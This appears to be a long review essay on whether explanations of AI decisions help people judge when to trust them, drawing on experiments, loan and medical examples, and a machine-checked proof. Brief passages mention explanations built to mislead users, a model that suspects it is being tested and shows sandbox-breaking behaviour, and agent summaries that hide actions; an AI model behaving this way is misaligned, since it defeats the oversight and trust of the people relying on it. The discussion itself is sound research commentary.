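*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, did much to lower expectations of explanations. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

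Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose from a fixed set of options. People who received an AI's predictions with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone, but only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the predictions without explanations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16).

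An advantage of 0.52 standard deviations would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th, while an advantage of 0.09 would move them to about the 54th. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 0.09 advantage would equal about 1.4 points. Most of the benefit of explained predictions therefore seems to come from the predictions themselves.

Even the small gain may partly reflect flaws in the studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from dropping participants afterwards. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk. The low-risk result was not statistically significant, and its interval, from −0.04 to 0.14, is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

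The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

Haag pooled accuracy rather than agreement and recovery. An average effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, as in the loan table. Individual experiments can show which happened.

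### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer. In the first two, students worked out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picked the missing panel.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap. To make the heatmap, the researchers covered small patches of the image and recorded how much the model's score changed.

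| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but reading its explanation only made them more confident. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation, so it did not help them notice the errors. No group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so part of the rise in confidence may have come from the extra look.

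The second experiment put 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI help and scored 24.6% on ten hard puzzles. The other four saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. One of these groups saw only the answers, while the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the model gave to each option. The four groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them, while the AI's answers alone would have scored 60%.

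Students who read the written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. With 20 students in each group and four wrong AI answers per student, that is 13 recoveries out of 80 against 30. The test for differences in recovery across all four groups with AI help gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and it did not compare these two groups separately.

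Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. Claude's mistakes may have been more tempting to accept than DCNet's.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far ahead of the second, and used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation reuses those students' answers, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that the students did not fully use the information in the probabilities.

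In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again answered six correctly. No group answered without its help.

| What students saw | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
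| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations had higher agreement and higher recovery. If the explanations had merely made students more inclined to accept whatever the AI said, recovery would have fallen. These students were the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. The difference in accuracy was clearly significant, but the significance of the difference in recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test result for both, probably through a copying error. Even students with the best explanations missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

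Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked better on the LSAT questions because the questions and explanations are both in words, whereas a student has to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. They acknowledge that the experiments also differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and the reliability of the probabilities, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which made its probabilities a poor warning of errors. The students' English could also have affected the results, because an explanation that restates a dense English paragraph may help a student understand the question. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and required good English but did not test it.

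### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation that contains only arguments for the AI's answer gives the reader no reason to doubt it. Palod and colleagues therefore tested explanations with arguments on both sides. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each person saw the AI's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

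Five groups of 25 people each saw an AI's answers. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw the AI's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. People's accuracy was 53.8% with answers alone and 60.4% with either two-sided explanations or reasoning traces. The traces had this result even though a trace may not be faithful to the model's computation.

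The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers follow from two other figures in the paper. People who saw reasoning traces accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong,

acceptance of wrong answers = 0.645 × 0.419 / 0.5 = 54%

acceptance of right answers = 0.645 × 0.581 / 0.5 = 75%

The same calculation works for every condition.

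| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The difference between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones measures how well they told the two apart. In Palod and colleagues' figures, reasoning traces improved this ability as much as two-sided explanations did, although their abstract claims that only two-sided explanations genuinely improved it. People who read traces accepted far more right answers than people who saw answers alone, and no more wrong ones. Summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones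 than answers alone did, though by a smaller margin than two-sided explanations, which Palod and colleagues say were the only condition to do both.

It is also uncertain whether any of the explanations helped. The main text contains no significance tests. Each condition produced about 200 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the 6.6-point advantage of two-sided explanations over answers alone has a 95% interval from about −3 to +16 points. The true interval is probably wider, because each person made eight judgements.

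If the figures are roughly right, people who saw both sides were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who read traces, but more cautious. Their acceptance rate was 7 percentage points lower for both right and wrong answers. That caution is useful when accepting a mistake does more harm than rejecting a correct answer, as it might with a drug dose.

Two-sided explanations would be a disadvantage compared with traces if the AI were more reliable. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, readers of traces would judge 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 46 = 72% of its answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations 0.9 × 67.7 + 0.1 × 53.1 = 66%. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. In practice, people would probably notice that the AI was usually right and accept more of its answers.

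The arguments against an answer were not always strong. In one problem, the AI gave the correct value of an integral, and the argument against it listed possible slips, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate step. Such a list does not show that anything is wrong, but the reader can use it to see which step to check.

People were poor judges of the explanations. In 83% of cases, they found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, the highest rate for any explanation, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the reasoning traces helpful in 56.5% of cases. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and their judgements were 55.8% accurate. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers and were 66.7% accurate. A confusing trace may have been a sign that the problem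 was hard for the model.

### When the explanation shares the mistake

A wrong answer usually comes with an explanation that supports it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a post. Each person saw the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores, which were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score.

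When a score was too low, the researchers also shifted the bars in the chart downwards. In one case, the chart showed the final grade as a strong negative and English as a negative, but the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected people to notice such conflicts and move away from the score.

People moved further from inaccurate scores than from accurate ones, by an average of 27 points compared with 15. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not, and the charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better. The finding about inaccurate scores needs repeating because it comes from an exploratory analysis, done after the planned test did not support the researchers' hypothesis. The explanations for these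 scores were also wrong in the same direction as the scores themselves. A chart that correctly showed good grades and fluent English next to a low score might have alerted people to the error.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

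People's accuracy did not differ significantly between explanation styles, or between having an explanation and having none. They followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further and slowed people down, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

If an AI is right 70% of the time, following it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, should add only (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 5 = 2 points of accuracy, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. But when Marusich and colleagues separated the AI's right and wrong predictions in another exploratory analysis, the extra reliance seemed to be largely on the wrong ones. If that result is correct, the explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, rather than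 just slightly more likely to follow all of them.

Fewer people also beat the AI's accuracy when they saw persuasive explanations, though the differences could be due to chance. Of the 80 people in each group, 24 beat it with predictions alone, 25 with neutral explanations, and 18 and 19 with the two persuasive styles.

### Contradictions, sources and warnings

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two features of a chatbot's response, supporting details and links to sources. They treat the supporting details as an explanation of why the answer is correct, but not necessarily of how the model reached it. Each of 308 people answered eight questions with two possible answers, and the AI was right on half of them.

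| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the AI's answers, without explanations, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's mistakes often matched what people already believed.

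Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, but the increase was 11 points for right answers and less than 5 for wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose slightly. Sources helped more, because they led people to rely more on right answers and 10 points less on wrong ones. The sources were real, relevant links, and the benefit might disappear if a chatbot invented them.

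Contradictions in the explanations also helped people spot wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, but the figures given were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the wrong answers to those three questions may have been easier to spot for other reasons. But several participants mentioned the conflicting population figures.

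Another approach is to warn people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK assess an AI's predictions of skin cancer. Everyone saw the AI's cancer score, a reliability score and a saliency map for 15 cases. Beforehand, participants received different introductions, one of which showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

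This was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. The set of cases a person saw made much more difference. The match did not improve over the 15 cases, and people hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and expecting it to be accurate. Ventura and colleagues measured only these ratings, so the study does not show whether the warning would lead anyone to reject a wrong prediction.

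### Is checking cheaper than solving?

These results look less contradictory if people use an explanation to check an answer only when that is worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall is quick. The explanations reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

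A simple formula captures the choice. A person has reason to check an answer if

q × d × V > k

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that checking will reveal the error, V the value of catching it and k the cost of checking. Say a model is wrong on 20% of loan files, checking catches half of the errors, and catching one saves the bank $300. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $300 = $30 per file. An officer who costs the bank $50 an hour should not spend an hour on it, but should spend ten minutes, which cost about $8.

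A good explanation lowers k by showing the officer where to look, or raises d by making errors easier to see. If the same explanation is fluent, it can also make the officer less likely to check, by lowering their estimate of q. If the officer comes to believe that the model is wrong on only 5% of files, checking seems worth just $7.50, which is too little to justify even ten minutes of work.

Several of the experiments support this hypothesis. People caught the contradictory claim about Brazil more often, and it took one division to check. The LSAT explanations set out an argument that students could compare with the text in front of them. In the experiment on incomes and exam results, participants could not use the explanation to determine whether a particular student had passed, and accuracy did not improve. Differences in pay could also explain some of the results. The LSAT students and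 Palod and colleagues' participants earned more for correct answers, while Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same, as did Marusich and colleagues. But the students who solved the visual puzzles also earned more for correct answers, and explanations did not help them.

The entrance-exam problems offer a further test, because people first said whether they could solve each one. Those who thought they could solve a problem given more time were 47.4% accurate with the AI's answer alone and 64.0% accurate with two-sided explanations. Explanations should help this group most, because they can follow a solution but would be slow to produce it. People who said they knew the answer did worse with two-sided explanations (61.5%, compared with 80.0% for the answer alone), but few people said this, so the comparison is unreliable. People who said they could not solve a problem at all did better with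 two-sided explanations (56.7%, compared with 46.7%), though they should have found the arguments hard to check.

The job applicants are a harder case for the hypothesis. Comparing five bars with a one-page CV is quick, but people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores. They may have had little to gain from checking, since Hunsicker and colleagues mention course credit for psychology students but no bonus for accurate ratings. Or the chart may have lowered their estimate of q, as an explanation that merely looks competent might. The experiment didn't measure either possibility.

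Checking sources also explains only part of their benefit. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 19.5% of the time without sources and about 27.4% of the time with them. When they had links, they clicked on one only a quarter of the time. They were right 37.0% of the time when they clicked and 24.2% of the time when they did not, so more than half of the gain occurred without anyone opening a source. The web addresses may have given people a clue, or seeing links may have reminded them that the answer could be wrong.

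A more serious weakness is that, outside the mazes, researchers have mostly seen the results before judging how hard the explanations were to check. The lack of improvement on the visual puzzles can be explained by the difficulty of translating written explanations into shapes. But if the students had recovered from more errors, that could have been explained too, because an explanation that says each row gains one triangle is easy to check by counting. The hypothesis also does not explain why the AI's explanations of LSAT questions worked so much better than the experts', when both were text that students could compare with the question.

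A fair test would first measure how long checking takes, for example by timing one group as they check a set of explained answers and another as they solve the same problems without help. The researchers would then use these times to predict which explanations should help people recover from wrong answers, and test the predictions on new people. They could also vary the checking time directly by giving everyone the same explanation but pointing only half of them to the line in the source that settles the question.

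If the hypothesis is right, an explanation of a lending decision is more useful when it points to something the loan officer can look up. An officer could check "Income of $40,000, from the payslip on page 3" in a minute and catch a misread figure, but "Income contributed −5 to the score" gives them nothing to look up. Even the first explanation only lets the officer check what went into the model, and nothing in the file can show whether this applicant would have repaid the loan.

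## Why an understandable system may still not deserve trust

Suppose the bank gives its loan officers explanations they can follow and check, and enough time to do so. The officers may understand the model's decisions quite well and still have little reason to trust it. An explanation may be dishonest, or true of only one case. The officers may be poor judges of the model's reasoning, or the model may serve someone else's interests.

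### Explanations that mislead

Whoever runs a model usually also decides how to explain it, and may want people to trust it more than it deserves. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how well explanations can produce such undeserved trust. They recruited 47 law students familiar with bail and asked what a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and failures to appear.

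Of the 47 students, 41 saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender appear | Jail terms and missed court dates appear | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

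Each group had about ten students, so 9.1% is one person, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. All three explanations matched the model's outputs more than 97% of the time, so they would all have passed a check of how well they predicted those outputs.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate, from 1 to 7, their trust in an AI's answers to 40 questions. Each answer came with an explanation written in ordinary sentences. Ten answers were right and had ordinary explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had explanations meant to keep people's trust.

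For about 65% of the answers, people said they based their rating on the explanation. In those cases, they rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and right ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Every wrong answer came with a manipulated explanation, so the study cannot show how much the manipulation raised the ratings. An honest attempt to justify a wrong answer might have led to nearly the same ratings.

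One defence is to let users, or someone acting for them, choose the questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore the bail model from different angles, including how it treated people of different races and genders. Only one of the six would have deployed it. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the idea is sound, because it is harder to prepare a misleading answer to a question someone else chose. An auditor with access to the model could go further by changing only the defendant's race and running the model again.

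Users' own knowledge also protects them from trusting wrong answers, but this protection is weakest on hard questions, where they need it most. On easy questions, participants in Fan and colleagues' study rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right answers at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

### One decision and the next

An accurate explanation of why a model refused one applicant may reveal little about why it refuses the next. The model might refuse the first because of debts and the second because of something the first explanation didn't mention.

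Reading many explanations helps with common faults but not with rare ones. Suppose a fault affects one decision in 1,000. An officer who reads 100 randomly chosen explanations has a

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

chance of never meeting it, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Afroogh and colleagues add that simplified models of a system tend to be least accurate near the line between one decision and another. Those are the borderline files for which an officer most wants an explanation.

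Trust is even harder to justify in new situations, because no past explanation covers them. Afroogh and colleagues cite models that learned to predict orbits but failed to apply Newton's mechanics to new tasks, because they had learned shortcuts that worked only for the original task. Hospitals face a similar problem when they use a model with patients or scanners unlike those in its training data. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, people often use explanations in these conditions to restore confidence, but the explanations may only add to the uncertainty.

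Explanations can still help people anticipate errors if they reveal that a model relies on something that someone knows may not last. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so in doubtful cases the model rightly treats their postcode as a sign of severe disease. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep doing so, and patients may have surgery they do not need. The error is hard to notice because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour sees the patient recover.

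A doctor who knew that the model used postcodes could ask whether the factory was still open. The explanation would identify an assumption to check before the harm appeared in statistics, although it would not show that the model had become unreliable. An explanation of how the model behaves in general would be more useful for this than explanations of single cases, which might never include the postcode.

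### When the system knows more than its user

Intrinsic trust, which comes from a model's reasoning, requires that reasoning to match the user's idea of good reasoning. But people often want a model because it can find patterns they have missed, and those patterns are likely to look odd to them.

Imagine 100 yes-or-no cases in which a doctor and a model disagree, and the model is right in 70 of them. The doctor reads the model's explanations and overrules it whenever its reasoning looks wrong. Suppose the reasoning looks wrong in 80% of the cases where the model is mistaken and 60% of those where it is right.

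| | Model right (70 cases) | Model wrong (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning looks wrong, doctor overrules | 42 | 24 |
| Reasoning looks fine, doctor follows | 28 | 6 |

The doctor makes 28 + 24 = 52 correct decisions, compared with 70 from following the model every time. The doctor's judgment of the reasoning is informative, since the reasoning looks odd more often when the answer is wrong, but it isn't reliable enough to justify overruling the model. Overruling would help only if odd-looking reasoning were more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as common among the model's wrong answers as among its right ones.

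Afroogh and colleagues list the belief that AI reasons as people do as a false assumption of explainable AI. They say current systems detect statistical patterns, whereas scientists form and test hypotheses. That description fits poorly now that AI has found long mathematical proofs in which every step follows logically. But their practical point still holds, because if a system reasons logically for longer than anyone can follow, a user can't judge it by comparing its reasoning with their own.

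Users can judge part of a model's reasoning without judging all of it. A doctor may not know whether an unfamiliar blood marker predicts a disease, but may know that a patient's sample was contaminated. A loan officer can rule out race as a factor without knowing why borrowers default. Users have better information than the model about these facts and rules, so their judgements can be right even when the model predicts better overall. An explanation is more useful for spotting such faults than for deciding whether the reasoning as a whole seems sound.

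### Understanding whose interests a system serves

The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. Suppose it earns $1,000 when a customer repays and loses $4,000 when a customer defaults. Its average result from lending at a risk of p is

(1 − p) × $1,000 − p × $4,000

which is zero when p is 20%. At the refused applicant's 30%, the bank would lose an average of $500 per loan, so its limit makes good business sense. It also means refusing ten such applicants in order to avoid three defaults, when the other seven would have repaid.

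If a guarantee halved the bank's loss on a default to $2,000, the bank would earn an average of $100 on the same loan and could approve it, even though the applicant's risk of default would still be 30%. A feature attribution explains where the 30% came from, but not why the limit is 20%, which depends on the bank's profits and losses. An applicant who understood both figures might reasonably conclude that the system was accurate but did not serve their interests.

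A similar conflict could arise in medicine if an AI ranked treatments by how long patients survive, but a particular patient cared more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma (2021) discuss this worry in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They attribute the problem to a lack of choice rather than opacity, and argue that the system should list several suitable treatments with their risks. Véliz and colleagues object that an opaque recommendation can contain hidden judgements about pain or longevity that the doctor and patient cannot question. Listing more treatments helps only partly, because the patient still needs to know which outcomes raise a treatment's rank.

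*Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* points out that trust involves expecting others to act competently and in good faith. An explanation of a model's reasoning mostly concerns competence, not the good faith of the people behind the model. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of tools for diagnosing rare diseases, draws on the idea that trusting medical AI can mean trusting those who develop and regulate it. Ploug and Holm (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

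A defender of explanations can answer that this applicant's distrust is warranted and came from an explanation. That reply is fair if the explanation covers the system's goal as well as its inputs, including who chose the goal and what each kind of error costs them. But the applicant may need the loan anyway, and the limit stays the same even if they know the bank set it to suit itself.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

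Trust can also be justified with very little understanding. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites Fields Medalist James Maynard, who notes that no human yet fully understands the proof.

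The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, nevertheless certified the proof a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, checks each step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The volunteers also confirmed that the theorem in the files was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions.

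The people who ran the checks also took precautions against deliberate tricks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as saying they used an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Mathematicians therefore have excellent reason to trust a proof they cannot follow, but they still need to understand the theorem's statement and what the checker does. Both are tiny compared with the proof. Mathematicians also want a shorter proof that people can read, because they want to understand why the hypothesis is true, not just know that it is.

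The bank has no such checker, because nothing in an applicant's file logically implies that the applicant will default. It finds out whether a borrower repays only after months or years, if at all. The bank, its customers and its regulator may also disagree about what makes a lending decision good, whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says.

A programmer could prove, for example, that the bank's software never reads the postcode or that it always refuses applicants above the 20% limit. Such proofs would be useful, but they would show only that the software follows the bank's rules, not that the rules are fair or the risk estimates accurate.

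### Validation instead of explanation

For most decisions, the closest substitute for a proof checker is a test on cases with known outcomes. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend rigorous testing of medical AI through internal validation, which uses data from the same source as the training data, and external validation, which uses data from elsewhere, such as another hospital. They consider validation a more direct way to achieve the goals usually associated with explainability, and they advise against requiring explanations for clinical AI until suitable methods exist.

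In decisions about individual patients, a faulty explanation can do harm, and an accurate one may be useless. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A good saliency map highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI that came with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

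*Beware explanations from AI in health care* argues that requiring explanations by law would currently mean accepting post-hoc ones, with all their weaknesses, because many of the AI devices that US regulators have approved use models nobody can interpret.

Validation can also miss a model's failures in a particular group if testers don't think to examine that group, as with the loan model that failed the self-employed. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 test patients, or 95%. Twenty of the patients have a rare condition, and the model is right for only 8 of them, compared with 942 of the other 980. Testers who looked only at the overall accuracy would miss this. An explanation showing that the model ignores the most important symptom of the rare condition would give them a reason to test it on more patients with that condition and measure the error properly.

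Explanations are most useful here for raising suspicions that validation can then test. This use is compatible with the position of Ghassemi and colleagues, who object to relying on explanations for individual patients and to requiring them by law.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against using a simplified copy of a model to explain it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A copy that matched the model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while an imperfect copy is sometimes wrong, and users will not know when. Rudin therefore recommends that developers build models people can read directly, so that the model itself serves as the explanation.

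Afroogh and colleagues recount an example from Rudin, in which a method for highlighting the important parts of an image was applied to a photograph of a dog. It highlighted almost the same area to explain the label "husky" as to explain the label "flute". The highlighting showed which part of the image the network used, but not how the network used it. Explanations can also make a model look biased in a way it isn't. Afroogh and colleagues mention a criminal-justice model that seemed to depend on race but probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

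The bail experiment supports Rudin, because its model was readable and almost all the students who saw it rejected it. The misleading explanations worked only on students who could not see the model. For loans, where readable models can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones, Rudin's advice seems right. A bank that uses an opaque model and a separate explanation should have to show what it gains by doing so.

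Rudin's proposal is less useful for photographs and language, for which nobody can build a readable model of comparable ability. In those areas, an imperfect explanation may be the only way to find a fault, which an engineer can then confirm by changing the input and running the real model. The classifier that had learned to associate "Posting" with atheism is an example. Most of the limits above also apply to readable models. A patient may follow every branch of the drug-dosing tree without knowing whether it is sound, and a bank could publish a readable rule that served only the bank.

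### A good record

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone understands the process. Durán and Jongsma apply this to medical AI. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, they argue, doctors are justified in believing that its next result is right. They express the idea as a comparison:

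P(next results right | reliable system) > P(next results right | unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

This claim is modest because it does not require any particular level of accuracy. That level has to come from the evidence that a system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma look for this evidence in tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results hold up when the modelling assumptions change, the record of similar systems, and expert judgement.

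They also argue that explanations cannot justify trust, because someone who uses a second program to explain an opaque model has no reason to believe the second program unless somebody explains that one too. Afroogh and colleagues present the same argument as a formal dilemma. A simplified copy that represents the original completely makes the original unnecessary, while an incomplete copy needs another model to explain how the two are related, and so on without end.

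Neither version seems decisive. A decision tree with five branches is not opaque, and one can measure how well it matches the original model, as with LIME, without a third model. If the copy is just as good as the original, a hospital can use the copy, which is what Rudin wants.

A stronger argument for reliabilism is that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. *"Just" accuracy?* discusses the view of the philosopher Alex John London, who gives priority to accuracy and observes that opaque decisions based on mere associations are commonplace in medicine. Véliz and colleagues answer that aspirin works in the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged algorithm can become unreliable when the world changes, as happened with the model that went on counting postcodes after the factory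 had closed. A model's behaviour in real use is also harder to predict from its record if it suspects that it is being tested, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this model suspects this more often than most recent Claude models.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability is enough, but they would also add transparency to the evidence of reliability, and at one point they call transparency necessary. Véliz and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the main argument. It would be more consistent to treat an explanation as one piece of evidence among several, most valuable when the system's track record is short or conditions have changed.

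They also concede that a reliable result justifies a belief but not yet an action. Suppose an algorithm correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the same estimate and put safety first. The doctors and parents still have to weigh the risk of sepsis against the side effects, even if the algorithm has a good record and comes with an explanation.

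### The call to move beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues go furthest, proposing in their 2026 paper that qualified experts certify what AI systems do, so that users can rely on the certificate as patients rely on tested medicines. Research into how models work would continue as a science, but researchers would no longer promise that its results will give ordinary users a reason to trust a system. The proposal is narrower than the term "paradigm shift" suggests, because it concerns post-hoc explanations of complex models for end users. It does not address readable models or the use of explanations to find bugs.

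Their argument is a good one for agents, AI systems that choose their own tools and carry out many steps. A neat summary afterwards can hide what an agent did, so they recommend records that nobody can alter and rules that the software enforces while the agent is running. But a record showing that an agent opened a file, read a figure and then sent a payment is itself a faithful explanation of part of how the result came about, and an investigator would want it.

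Certification also shifts the question of trust to the certifiers, who choose the tests, decide how many errors are acceptable and may depend on the developers for their income. Publishing what they tested would help outsiders judge them. A certificate covers a system as a whole, so it is of little use to someone who believes the system got their own case wrong.

### Contesting a decision

The refused applicant may not care whether the bank's model deserves trust in general. Suppose the bank recorded "twelve months in the job" because its records start from a promotion, but the applicant has worked for the same employer for six years. An explanation that mentions the twelve months lets the applicant spot the error and send in an old contract. To do this, the applicant doesn't need to trust the model, understand the rest of it or know how often it is right.

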